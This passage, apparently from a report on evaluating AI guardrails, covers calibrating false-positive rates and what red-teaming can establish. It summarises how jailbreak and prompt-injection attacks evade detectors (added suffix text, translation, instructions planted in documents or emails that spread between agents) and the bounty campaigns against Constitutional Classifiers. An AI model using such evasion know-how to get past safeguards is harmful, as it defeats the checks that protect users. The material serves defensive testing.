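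*Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) reports this scatter for a watermark detector, which faces the same statistical problem. The target was 5%, and the data were split at random 20 times into 200 calibration and 800 test examples. The measured false-positive rate averaged 4.8% but ranged from 2.4% to 8.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points, about what chance alone would produce. A developer who tried only one split could have reported any figure in that range.

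### What harmless test sets estimate

More examples reduce this scatter, but they don't help if they are the wrong kind of example.

| Kind of set | Examples | What a false-positive rate on it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Curated instructions | Dolly, Alpaca | the rate on clear, self-contained tasks written to train chatbots |
| Samples of real use | ToxicChat, WildChat | the rate on the service that supplied the sample, at that time |
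| Deliberately difficult prompts | XSTest, OR-Bench, NotInject | how often the guardrail makes a particular kind of mistake |

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions, 25 of each of ten types, that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). The original version of Meta's Llama 2 chat model refused 24 of the 25 about violence or crime in a safe context, such as a video game, but only 3 of the 25 about public figures and institutions. Its overall refusal rate of 38% gives all ten types equal weight, although users don't ask them equally often. Röttger and colleagues call some types contrived, such as questions about fictional characters' private details. They add that doing well on a type doesn't necessarily show a general strength, although failing on it reveals a specific weakness.

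*OR-Bench* (2024) automates the approach with a pipeline that generates prompts likely to provoke needless refusals. Results depend heavily on which set of prompts is used. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested an instruction that primes a model to refuse. With that instruction, 86% of a sample of OR-Bench prompts went unanswered, compared with 39% of a different set of 100 harmless prompts.

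*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences for testing prompt-injection detectors. Each sentence contains one, two or three words that are common in injections, such as "ignore". ProtectAI's detector flagged 43% of the sentences, compared with 14% of harmless examples from two other benchmarks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that IBM's Granite guardrail flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three, so its overall false-positive rate depends on how many sentences of each kind the set contains.

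A detector's false-positive rate can be higher in use than on a difficult test set. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 0.3% of NotInject but 4.8% of the other harmless examples. NotInject is difficult for detectors that react to certain words, and Llama Guard makes different mistakes.

Difficult sets can also exaggerate the differences between guardrails. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, tests six variants of a guardrail that reads the protected model's internal activity. On difficult prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench, one variant flagged 6% and the others 14% to 15%. On harmless text from Alpaca and WildChat, all six flagged between 3.7% and 5.1%. The choice of test set therefore affects the estimated precision. If 1% of requests were harmful and the guardrail caught 95% of them, its precision would be 6% at a false-positive rate of 15%, and 19% at a rate of 4%.

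### Thresholds set on curated prompts

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested whether thresholds set on curated prompts hold on real ones. They used four detectors that read a language model's internal activity:

- MTK compares a prompt, layer by layer, with 1,600 stored examples, half of them malicious.
- GradSafe compares the changes that a prompt would cause in the model's parameters with those from safe and unsafe examples.
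- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's hidden states.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on those states.

A fifth detector, the text baseline, measures perplexity, or how improbable the wording is under a language model. The researchers ran all five detectors with four chat models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters) and twelve families of jailbreak.

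Each threshold was first set for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 Dolly prompts. MTK's rate stayed close to 5% on other Dolly prompts, but on 500 real user prompts from ToxicChat it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chat model. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could plausibly raise the rate to about 9%, but most combinations of detector and model exceeded that. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations were above 5%.

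The number of calibration prompts wasn't the cause. When the researchers calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, its false-positive rate was lower than when they used Dolly. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference. Part of the explanation is that MTK's stored examples and the probe's training data include other Dolly prompts, so both methods score Dolly prompts as unusually safe. But GradSafe and the perplexity baseline, which don't use Dolly, also had false-positive rates above 5% on ToxicChat with every model. Thresholds transferred more reliably between ToxicChat and WildChat, though still imperfectly.

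The researchers then recalibrated the threshold on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts. MTK's false-positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts fell to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but detection fell too. With Llama 2, the original threshold had caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across the twelve families, but it had also flagged 24% of real users' harmless prompts. The recalibrated threshold caught an average of 57% of attacks.

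### High AUROC, almost no detection

The averages conceal families that MTK almost entirely missed after recalibration, despite high AUROC.

| Chat model | Attack family | AUROC | Detection rate at the 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | SAA (adds a string of text after the request) | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| Llama 2 | Zulu (translates the request) | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| Llama 3 | SAA | 0.918 | 0.2% |
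| Mistral | AutoDAN (evolves jailbreak templates) | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| Mistral | DrAttack (splits the request into parts) | 0.928 | 12.4% |
| Llama 2 | JailJudge (a mixed set of jailbreaks) | 0.895 | 54.8% |

JailJudge has the lowest AUROC in the table and by far the highest detection rate. The first row shows how this can happen. An AUROC of 0.942 means that, on average, 5.8% of harmless prompts score higher than an SAA attack. The SAA prompts share one underlying request and differ mainly in the added text, so their scores are very similar. Lowering the threshold from just above those scores to just below them can therefore take the detector from missing nearly all the attacks to catching them all.

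With Llama 2, detection of SAA rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, a difference of 11 of the 500 harmless prompts. A different calibration sample could have put the threshold on the other side of the attacks' scores, so neither 11% nor 100% is a reliable estimate of future detection. If one request in 10,000 were an SAA attack, the lower threshold, which detected every attack, would be worth using when a miss is more than about 250 times as bad as a false alarm. Tehabsim and colleagues, however, regard the near-total miss with Llama 3 as stable.

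Because the SAA prompts share one request, the researchers also built 850 attacks of the same type from different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of them with Llama 2 and 0.7% with Llama 3. It caught 93.5% and 96.9% of the requests without the added text, so the added text was what prevented detection.

At a stricter false-positive target of 1%, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. MTK with Llama 3 had the highest average AUROC, 0.962, but caught 17% of attacks. With Llama 2, MTK had a much higher AUROC than the perplexity baseline (0.935 against 0.574) but caught fewer attacks (12.5% against 17%), so an operator who chose by AUROC would have picked the worse detector for a 1% target. The perplexity baseline detected every SAA attack on three of the four models but was poor at finding fluent attacks.

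The examples stored in a detector also affect which attacks it catches. The researchers replaced 200 of MTK's malicious examples with ones shaped like SAA attacks and recalibrated the threshold. With Llama 3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With Mistral, the same change reduced detection of the other families from 47% to under 10% and didn't improve detection of SAA. A developer who fixes a gap this way therefore needs to retest every other family.

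The study tested research detectors on small, older models, and some of the detectors were adapted from the originals. Commercial guardrails may do better. The attackers used published prompts and did not adapt them to the detectors, so the detection rates are probably too high. Each family of prompts counts equally in the averages, though one has 19 prompts and others have 500. The rates also count every attack prompt flagged, including many that might have achieved nothing. When the researchers checked 40 answers that an automated judge had labelled harmful, only three met a stricter standard of giving usable help.

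These limits affect the detection figures more than the finding about thresholds. *SpecGuard* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a detector of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model. The detector could distinguish requests that triggered a backdoor from ordinary ones across chat, mathematics, programming and summarisation, but a threshold set on one kind of task could be badly wrong for another.

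### No false alarms in calibration, many on new tasks

Legitimate tasks can differ from the calibration set even within one application. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested DonkeyRail, a guardrail for agents that read and write email. DonkeyRail raises an alarm when a reply closely resembles emails the agent has retrieved, because a malicious instruction can spread by getting each agent to copy it. But legitimate replies can also resemble those emails, as when a user asks the agent to quote an email or reuse a template.

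Xiao collected 192 legitimate replies for calibration and 192 for testing from each of two language models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. Both sets had the same four kinds of task, but the test set used new request templates and formats for the stored emails. Xiao set the threshold just above the fourth-highest calibration score, so that at most three calibration replies would raise an alarm. None did for either model, so the four highest scores must have been tied.

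On the new tasks, the same rule flagged 15 of Luna's replies (7.8%) and 69 of Sol's (35.9%). Zero alarms in 192 independent cases would put the true rate below about 1.6%, but the calibration replies came from only 24 request templates. If only the templates were independent, the upper bound would be about 12%, so chance could explain Luna's rate but not Sol's.

The stricter threshold also removed most of the protection. Luna wrote 19 replies that passed a planted instruction on to two other agents. DonkeyRail caught 11 of them at its default threshold but only one after calibration. Sol never passed on the instruction, so its replies provide no evidence about detection.

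Half of the legitimate tasks asked for quotation or template reuse, so the false-positive rates describe this mix and could be much lower in a normal inbox. At the default threshold, DonkeyRail flagged all 96 of Sol's quotation and template replies and none of its 48 ordinary acknowledgements, so changing the mix could produce almost any overall rate. Xiao also changed the templates and the email formats together, so the experiment can't show which change kept the threshold from holding its false-positive rate. In an earlier run with the same templates in both sets, the calibrated threshold raised no false alarms, but it caught none of the 13 replies that spread the instruction.

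Xiao's audit of DonkeyRail's published results found that the developers had estimated the error rates in all 21 configurations by interpolating between points on the ROC curve instead of counting decisions at the stated threshold. One false-positive rate published as 50% was actually 1.5%.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is a way to set a threshold with a mathematical guarantee about false alarms. It works with any guardrail that gives scores:

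1. Freeze the guardrail so that its scoring no longer changes.
2. Score n harmless examples that played no part in building it.
3. For each new case with score s, calculate p = (1 + the number of calibration scores at or above s) / (n + 1).
4. Raise an alarm if p is no higher than the target false-positive rate.

The value p measures how unusual such a high score would be for a harmless case, not the probability that the case is harmless.

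The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the new harmless case and the calibration examples were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new case is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so its chance of being among the top k is k/(n + 1). Independent samples from the same unchanging traffic are exchangeable.

With 200 examples and a 1% target, p is low enough to raise an alarm only if the new case scores above the second-highest calibration example. The probability of this for a harmless case is 2/201, or just under 1%. The simple percentile rule described earlier uses the third-highest score, which gives 3/201, or about 1.5%. Conformal calibration corrects this small bias. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) notes that the standard method also has a lower bound. Here, this means the false-positive rate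 is at most 1/(n + 1) below the target if there are no ties. With fewer than 99 examples, p can never be as low as 1%, so the guardrail never raises an alarm.

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. With 200 examples, about 40% of sets would produce a threshold with a true false-positive rate above 1%, and one in twenty would produce a rate above 2.3%. An operator who calibrates once and uses that threshold for a year could therefore have a rate above 1% for the whole year.

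*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on phishing and spam filters, using 2,000 legitimate emails for calibration and a target false-positive rate of 1%. When 2% of emails were malicious, the language model BERT produced 58 false positives per 10,000 emails with conformal calibration, compared with 83 when its threshold was tuned on a separate validation set. The 95% confidence interval for this reduction of 25 is 10 to 43. Detection barely changed, falling from 99.6% to 99.5%.

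The saving is real, but it came from a slightly stricter threshold. Choosing the same threshold by another method would have given the same result, as Bista and colleagues acknowledge. The tuned threshold had also met the 1% target, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%.

Conformal calibration made more difference with Claude Sonnet 4, which gave only 11 distinct scores. The tuned threshold had a false-positive rate of 4.0%, four times the target. Conformal calibration lowered it to 0.8% but also reduced detection from 93.8% to 87.5%. With so few distinct scores, the threshold can only move in large steps. For GPT-4o, moving to the available threshold with a false-positive rate below 1% reduced detection from 88.7% to 56.4%, which the researchers consider too low to use. Averaging three varied answers from GPT-4o gave finer scores, and detection was 73% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

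Thresholds were more reliable when they were calibrated on more examples, much as the theory predicts. With 100 emails, BERT's false-positive rate averaged 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, so many thresholds missed the target. With 1,000, the standard deviation was 0.2 points. Bista and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 legitimate examples, and having people review everything until an operator has that many.

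### When traffic changes

If new traffic differs from the calibration set, exchangeability fails and the guarantee no longer holds. Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate Enron emails and tested it on the SpamAssassin collection, where the false-positive rate was 2.1% against a target of 1%. Conformal calibration on Dolly prompts would have had the same problem on ToxicChat, because the formula doesn't account for how real users write.

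If the traffic changes only slightly, the false-positive rate still has a useful upper limit. Suppose a new group of customers now sends 5% of harmless traffic and the rest stays the same. In the worst case, the guardrail flags everything the new group sends, and the overall rate rises from 1% to about 6%. To use this limit, an operator has to know how much the traffic has changed. The scores can also change while the traffic stays the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) found that an update to the guarded model could raise the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold from 1% to 15%.

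The calibration set may be unrepresentative from the start. If an operator collects "confirmed harmless" cases from traffic that an earlier filter let through, the set will lack the harmless cases that the filter wrongly stopped. A new guardrail with similar weaknesses will then get too low a threshold and raise more false alarms than intended.

Even with perfect exchangeability, conformal calibration does not guarantee any level of attack detection. A guardrail that assigned scores at random would meet the 1% false-positive target but catch only 1% of attacks.

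### How many harmless cases a low rate requires

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a guardrail with 95% detection needs a false-positive rate of about 0.1% for half its alarms to be correct. By the 3/n rule, showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless cases with no false alarms. The 500 ToxicChat prompts in *Beyond AUROC* could show at best that a rate was below 0.6%.

A good guardrail will often raise a false alarm or two in a test of this size. One with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of raising none in 3,000 cases. The tester then needs a larger sample:

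| False alarms seen | Harmless cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | about 10,500 |
| 10 | about 17,000 |

To give that guardrail an 80% chance of passing, the tester needs roughly 19,500 cases and can accept up to 12 false alarms. When harm occurs once in 10,000 requests, the required false-positive rate is 0.0095%, and showing that rate takes about 31,500 cases with no false alarms. All these figures assume independent cases, so thousands of requests from a few dozen users would provide much weaker evidence.

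When harm is rare, nearly every request in a random sample of traffic is harmless, so the tester can estimate the false-positive rate by running the guardrail on the whole sample and reading only the requests it flags. In 100,000 requests, a guardrail with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would raise about 100 false alarms. If the guardrail flags 0.08% of a large sample in which harm is rare, the false-positive rate on that sample can't be much above 0.08%, however the flagged requests are labelled. The detection rate is far harder to measure, because the harmful requests the guardrail missed are mixed in with all the others that raised no alarm.

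### Mistaken labels

Calibration is more sensitive to wrong labels than this kind of count, because harmful requests in a supposedly harmless set tend to get the highest scores. Suppose 10 of 2,000 calibration examples are harmful and the guardrail gives them the top ten scores. With a 0.1% false-positive target, the threshold will be at the third-highest score, well above every harmless example. The guardrail will then miss harmful requests that score like the other eight.

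Shire and Kim deliberately produced an extreme version of this. They added high-scoring harmful prompts to a set of 1,000 harmless ones until the harmful prompts made up 1% of the set, then reset the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. The guardrail then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Accidental mistakes would usually do less damage, but someone should still read the highest-scoring calibration examples before relying on the threshold.

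Public samples of real use can contain harmful prompts even after filtering. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses 100,000 WildChat prompts to estimate how often models refuse requests in deployment. Beam refused 2.3% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B refused 4.3%. WildChat's makers removed toxic prompts, but the report warns that some of the rest may still be harmful under some safety policies, so the ideal refusal rate isn't zero. For a guardrail with a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, the unknown number of harmful prompts in such a sample could easily exceed the number of false alarms.

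### Languages and other subgroups

The overall false-positive rate can also be low when the rate for some users is high. If 5% of harmless requests are in one language, and the guardrail flags 10% of those and 0.5% of the rest, the overall rate is about 1%. Speakers of that language get twenty times as many false alarms per request as everyone else.

*TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested guardrails on 665 prompts from Taiwan, a fifth of them unsafe. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 2.6% of the safe prompts, but it missed 43.6% of the unsafe ones. About 69% of the unsafe prompts it missed used a kind of rhetorical question, common in Taiwanese internet slang, that can present an insult as a casual enquiry. Someone who checked only the false-positive rate would have thought the guardrail was working well in Taiwan.

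When "controversial" was counted as unsafe, Qwen Guard wrongly flagged 21 safe prompts, 18 of them about politics. One was a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine, written as Taiwan's president. Chu and colleagues labelled it safe because people in Taiwan discuss such topics freely, and they note that the expected label for a prompt can differ between places that share a language. A translated test set would keep its original labels, so local reviewers need to check the labels as well as the text.

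The false-positive rates in that study may understate the rates on real Taiwanese traffic, because the researchers drew the safe examples from text that automated filters had scored as low in toxicity. Their own guardrail, trained on data from the same pool as the test, wrongly flagged one of 532 safe prompts (0.2%), though the true rate could be as high as 0.9%.

A claim about the false-positive rate in a subgroup needs a large enough sample from that subgroup. In a random sample of 3,000 harmless requests, a language that accounts for 2% of traffic supplies about 60. Even if none of them raises an alarm, the false-positive rate for that language could still be nearly 5%. Showing a rate below 0.1% in each of 20 languages would take at least 3,000 harmless requests per language, or 60,000 in total, and more if the guardrail raised any false alarms.

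## Adversarial tests: what red-teaming can establish

Testers can use three thousand ordinary requests to measure how often a guardrail blocks harmless users, but those requests may not include any attacks. To measure what the guardrail misses, testers usually have to supply the attacks themselves. They can replay a fixed set of known attacks or do red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the guardrail fail.

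| Where the harmful cases come from | Question the test answers |
|---|---|
| A fixed set of published attacks | How much of what is already known does the guardrail catch? |
| Attackers who adapt to the guardrail | How much effort does it take to get past it? |
| Harm that occurs in real use | How often does the guardrail miss harm in practice? |

Some defences that performed well against fixed attacks have done poorly under adaptive testing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, reports that several kinds of defence have repeatedly proved weak under such testing. The survey recommends using both held-out attacks, which developers keep out of training, and adaptive attacks. Held-out attacks show whether a defence works beyond the examples it learned from, and adaptive attacks show whether it has only moved the weak point elsewhere.

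Neither kind of test estimates the miss rate in use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that a test with no failures puts no limit on harm in deployment unless something links the test cases to the real ones. Kaur compared two attack benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This is expected, since most real queries are innocent, and the prompts could still resemble real attacks. Checking that would take a large collection of real attack traffic, and Kaur knows of none that is public.

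### Why a success rate is not a failure rate

An average over chosen attacks depends on how many of each type the tester chose. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, ran three prompt-injection detectors on four sets of attacks. The larger version of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 produced these results at a single threshold:

| Attack set | Attacks | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 396 | 4 | 1% |
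| Injections sent as direct prompts | 263 | 140 | 53% |
| Harmful content placed in documents | 60 | 13 | 22% |
| Instructions in documents that change the assistant's task | 150 | 104 | 69% |
| All four sets | 869 | 261 | 30% |

The miss rate is 30% if every attack is weighted equally, 36% if every attack set is weighted equally, and 54% if the jailbreaks are excluded. None of these rates is the chance that the next attack will get through, because attackers who find out which type works best will send more of it. The miss rate in use could therefore climb towards 69% or beyond with no change in the detector. *Beyond AUROC*, described earlier, found even wider differences between attack families.

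Average success rates also depend on how many attempts count as one attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a published comparison in which one attack method succeeded on 89% of questions and another on 31%. The first method's score came from generating 392 responses per question and judging the most promising one, while the second's came from judging a single response. If each response independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. In a guardrail test, the fair number of attempts depends on the system around the guardrail. For example, an attacker who loses their account after three alarms can't make 392 attempts without regaining access.

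The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded also makes mistakes, and its false positives matter most when successes are rare. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge correctly labels 90% of the successes but mislabels 5% of the failures as successes. The measured success rate is then 5.9%, and most of the recorded successes are errors. Results for two systems may not be comparable even when the judge is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half the attacks on each system succeed and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%.

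Some test questions aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten questions that another study had used as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity, and found that answering would clearly break the rules in only one case. A guardrail that correctly let the rest through would look weak on that test.

### Constitutional Classifiers, 2025

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guardrails meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers write rules about what is and isn't allowed, use a language model to generate examples from the rules, and train classifiers on the examples. Red-teamers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, argue that a non-expert would need reliable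 help with many steps, so one leaked answer matters much less than a universal jailbreak. A guardrail can therefore pass this test even if some harmful answers get out.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer all ten test questions. About 183 of them actively took part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and participants' own reports that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417). The participants knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

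To grade an answer, the researchers had an unguarded model answer the same question and listed the key information in its responses. Another language model then checked how much of that information the attacker had obtained. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the average unguarded one. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When an answer had to match the full detail of an unguarded one, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six across all their reports.

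The hardest question had passing answers in only four reports and the easiest in more than 30, so a test with ten easier questions might have ended differently. The grading also made the prototype look worse than it was, because long answers got higher scores. Sharma and colleagues think many high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's.

A more serious limitation is that the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it with automated attacks. This version let through 4.4% of the attacks, compared with 86% for the model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. The thousands of hours of human red-teaming therefore tested the prototype, not the version with the low refusal rate.

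Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public demo in February 2025 in which participants tried to get a model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days. Four participants did over the next two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The success rate was 1.2% if we count only the 339 people who got past at least one question, and 0.03% if we count all 13,960 who tried the demo.

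Anthropic notes that the demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants got immediate feedback from an automated grader, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions to learn whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, although in normal use it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them.

### Constitutional Classifiers++, 2026

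In January 2026 Anthropic described a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++. It is a cascade in which the first stage monitors the model's internal activity and the second evaluates the question and answer together. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, red-teamers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found no universal jailbreak but one "high-risk vulnerability", an attack that produced answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight questions.

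Attackers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. Anthropic gives the rate as 0.005 per thousand queries, the lowest of any system it has tested. But a rate based on one vulnerability is imprecise. If attempts were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand. The earlier system, which Anthropic rebuilt for comparison, had a rate of 0.019, inside that range. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up one vulnerability or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed half the questions and raised the rewards between campaigns, so the attackers' task wasn't quite the same. The new system is probably harder to defeat, but these counts can't show by how much.

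The saving in computation is much clearer. The added computation fell from 23.7% to about 1%, and in a direct comparison the new system used 3.5% as much computation as the old one. The drop in refusals is harder to interpret because the two reported figures measure different things. Anthropic reports a fall from 0.38% to 0.05%, or 87%. The first figure is the increase in the refusal rate on 5,000 conversations in the original study, while the second is the share of queries flagged during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Compared with Anthropic's rebuilt version of the old system, which refused 0.073% of recent traffic, the new system cut refusals by about a third.

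### Refusals on traffic and false alarms

The refusal rate on traffic is higher than the false-positive rate because some refusals are correct. Suppose a guardrail refuses 0.05% of queries and detects 95% of harmful ones. If one query in 100,000 is harmful, only about 2% of refusals are correct and the false-positive rate is almost 0.05%. If one in 2,500 is harmful, 76% of refusals are correct and the false-positive rate is about 0.012%. An operator can therefore use the refusal rate as a cautious estimate of the false-positive rate.

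An increase in refusals can underestimate the classifiers' own false-positive rate because it leaves out harmless conversations that the classifiers flagged but Claude would have refused anyway. In the 2025 test, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in 5,000. Anthropic calls the rise not statistically significant, but the lack of significance is weak evidence that the classifiers caused no extra refusals. If the classifiers can only add refusals, they caused all 19, and the 95% interval for the increase is about 0.23 to 0.59 points.

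Both figures are also averages over all traffic. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase on chemistry questions, so a chemistry student would meet more false alarms than average. The 0.05% comes from a trial that recorded the new classifiers' refusals without enforcing them. In live use, some users would reword a refused question and try again, which could raise the number of refusals per query.

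### Detectors that are confident when they miss

A guardrail can save reviewers' time by handling the clear cases automatically and sending only the uncertain ones to people. This works only if the attacks it would otherwise miss are among the uncertain cases. Biswas tested this condition on two sizes of Prompt-Guard-2 and on ProtectAI's detector. Biswas set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on 399 harmless direct prompts and kept it fixed on the other test sets.

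Detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks. Wherever a detector missed at least ten, it rated the missed attacks, on average, at least 99% likely to be harmless. If an operator sent every case scored between 0.2 and 0.8 to a reviewer, the reviewer would see none of these missed attacks.

Some of this apparent confidence follows from the thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028, so every missed attack scored below 0.028 by definition. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that the missed attacks' average scores were between two and thirty times lower than the thresholds. Whether review could still find these attacks depends on how they rank among the harmless cases that passed, which may have even lower scores.

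Biswas's results include both situations. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model, missed 81% of the instructions that change an assistant's task and was just as confident about its misses. But its AUROC on that set was 0.91, so most attacks scored higher than most harmless documents. An operator who reviewed the highest-scoring documents that passed could probably find many of the missed attacks. ProtectAI's detector had an AUROC of 0.42 on the same set. It flagged 40% of harmless documents and only 31% of attacks, so starting a review with its highest scores might work worse than picking documents at random.

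Biswas concludes that sending uncertain cases to review will help least where it is most needed. That is right if "uncertain" means a score near 0.5. If the operator instead reviews a fixed share of the highest-scoring documents that the detector passed, how much review helps depends on the detector and the attack, so the operator has to test it on new kinds of attack. For attacks that rank no higher than harmless documents, the operator has to select cases for review another way, such as by sampling passed documents at random or using a second detector that makes different mistakes.

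Biswas ran the document-based attacks against a small undefended model, and 41% of them worked. The attacks that ProtectAI's detector missed worked about as often as the ones it caught, so the misses were not just weak attacks that would have failed anyway. The detector missed 64% of the attacks that worked. All the document-based attacks came from a single benchmark, so the exact rates may not carry over to other documents.

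### From hours of effort to an estimate of risk

An estimate of how long it takes to defeat a guardrail is more useful if a developer can connect it to harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could do this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below some limit in a particular setting. The paper's example concerns novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who want to use an AI assistant to cause large-scale harm.

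First, experts write a set of requests that such a person would need to make. Red-teamers try to get answers to them, and the developer records how many requests each red-teamer has completed after each hour of effort. Bans would interrupt this work, so instead of banning red-teamers, the developer adds a time penalty to their records, based on a separate test of how long it takes to regain access after a ban. The result is a curve of evasion time against requests completed.

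The second part is a model of how people respond to that delay. Let a be the number of attempts a year, D the harm from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of the time people are willing to spend, and p(t) the probability of success after time t. The expected harm per year is then

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The guardrail lowers R by delaying progress. If someone would reach a given chance of success after time t with an unguarded assistant, and evading the guardrail for the same requests takes an extra time E, they reach that chance only after t + E. For example, if 30 days with an unguarded assistant gives a person a 10% chance of success and evasion adds 60 days, reaching 10% takes 90 days. If 40% of those who try would persist for 30 days but only 5% for 90, the guardrail cuts the number who reach a 10% chance to an eighth. The developer compares the resulting R with the risk if the assistant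 didn't exist, since some people would succeed without it.

The model by Clymer and colleagues includes an assumption about how long attackers will persist, which a count of the hours needed to evade a guardrail leaves out. A guardrail that takes 60 days to evade is very effective against people who give up after a month but nearly useless against people who would spend a year. The number of attempts, the harm from each and attackers' patience are all estimated by expert judgement, and Clymer and colleagues describe the model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. An operator who can't defend those estimates can still use evasion time to compare two guardrails.

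The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles as a step-by-step plan, which Clymer and colleagues follow. The developer states which harm and which attackers the safeguards must stop, describes the safeguards, tests them before and after release, and then writes the argument. Naming the attackers first helps a reader judge whether the red team was at least as capable as those attackers.

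### Who attacks, and for how long

Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers to be more skilled than the novices they stand in for, with at least the same resources and information. They also want red-teamers to be paid more if they break the safeguards, and to own no shares in the developer. Even a very good team can miss weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a team's composition, its instructions and the number of attack rounds can significantly change what the team finds. Red-teamers also can't try illegal methods, so experts have to guess how much those would help an attacker. A test designed around novices is also weak evidence about what organised groups could do.

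A red-teaming campaign can total thousands of hours even if each person spends little time on it. The estimated 4,720 hours for the 2025 prototype average 26 hours per active participant. The one serious vulnerability in Constitutional Classifiers++ took 30 hours to find. A campaign in which 200 people each spend a few days therefore reveals little about what one determined person could find in six months, unless the participants build on each other's work. Attackers may also get further in an hour as language models improve, since some participants in 2025 used these models to help develop their attacks.

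A test's result can depend on when the test ends. If Anthropic had closed its demo after five days, it would have reported that nobody had answered all eight questions. All four successes came in the last two days. If each had been equally likely to fall on any of the seven days, the chance of this happening would be under 1%. Participants had probably learned from earlier attempts, and Anthropic had announced cash prizes on the third day. Developers can avoid suspicion that they stopped at a convenient moment by fixing the test's length in advance.

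*STADS* (2018), a paper on software testing, gives the classical estimate that after n tests without an error, the next test has a 1/(n + 2) chance of finding one. After 1,000 such tests, the chance is about 0.1%. This estimate applies when the next test is much like the earlier ones, but an attacker's next attempt may draw on everything the first thousand revealed. Kaur therefore counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains. A second trial needs a fresh start with different people and no shared knowledge.

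Kaur also explains how much one failed campaign should lower the odds that a guardrail is weak. Suppose a campaign would defeat 90% of weak guardrails and 10% of strong ones. If it fails, the odds that the guardrail is weak drop to a ninth of what they were. If the same campaign would instead defeat 85% of strong guardrails, its failure cuts the odds by only a third. Testers can estimate how often a campaign defeats weak guardrails with a positive control, in which they run the same campaign against a guardrail with a known weakness. If the red team misses that weakness, its failure to find one elsewhere is not very reassuring. Kaur reports that developers almost never publish such a rate.

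### Changes between the test and real use

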